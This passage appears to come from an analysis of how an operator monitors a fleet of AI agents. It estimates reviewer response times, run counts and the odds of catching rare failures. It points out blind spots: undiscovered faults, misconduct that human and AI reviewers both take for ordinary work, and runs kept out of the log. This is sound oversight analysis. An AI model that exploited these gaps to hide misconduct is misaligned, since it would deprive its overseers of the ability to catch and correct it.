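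Human reviewers would be too slow to respond to a sudden fault across the whole fleet, so the operator also needs automatic limits and pauses. Even a reviewer who started on an affected run within minutes would need about 45 minutes to reach a verdict, and by then the agents would have completed about 2,300 more runs. If only the 50 test agents had received the fault, they would have completed about 23 runs in that time.

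A failure that occurs once in a million runs would happen about six times a year. The reviewers would have a 47% chance of reading one of those runs that year if the AI reviewers could recognise the failure, and about a 1% chance if they couldn't. The plan would also miss a fault that no task had yet triggered, and misconduct that looks like ordinary work to both people and AI reviewers. None of the ten reviewers would see runs that never reach the log, like OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July.
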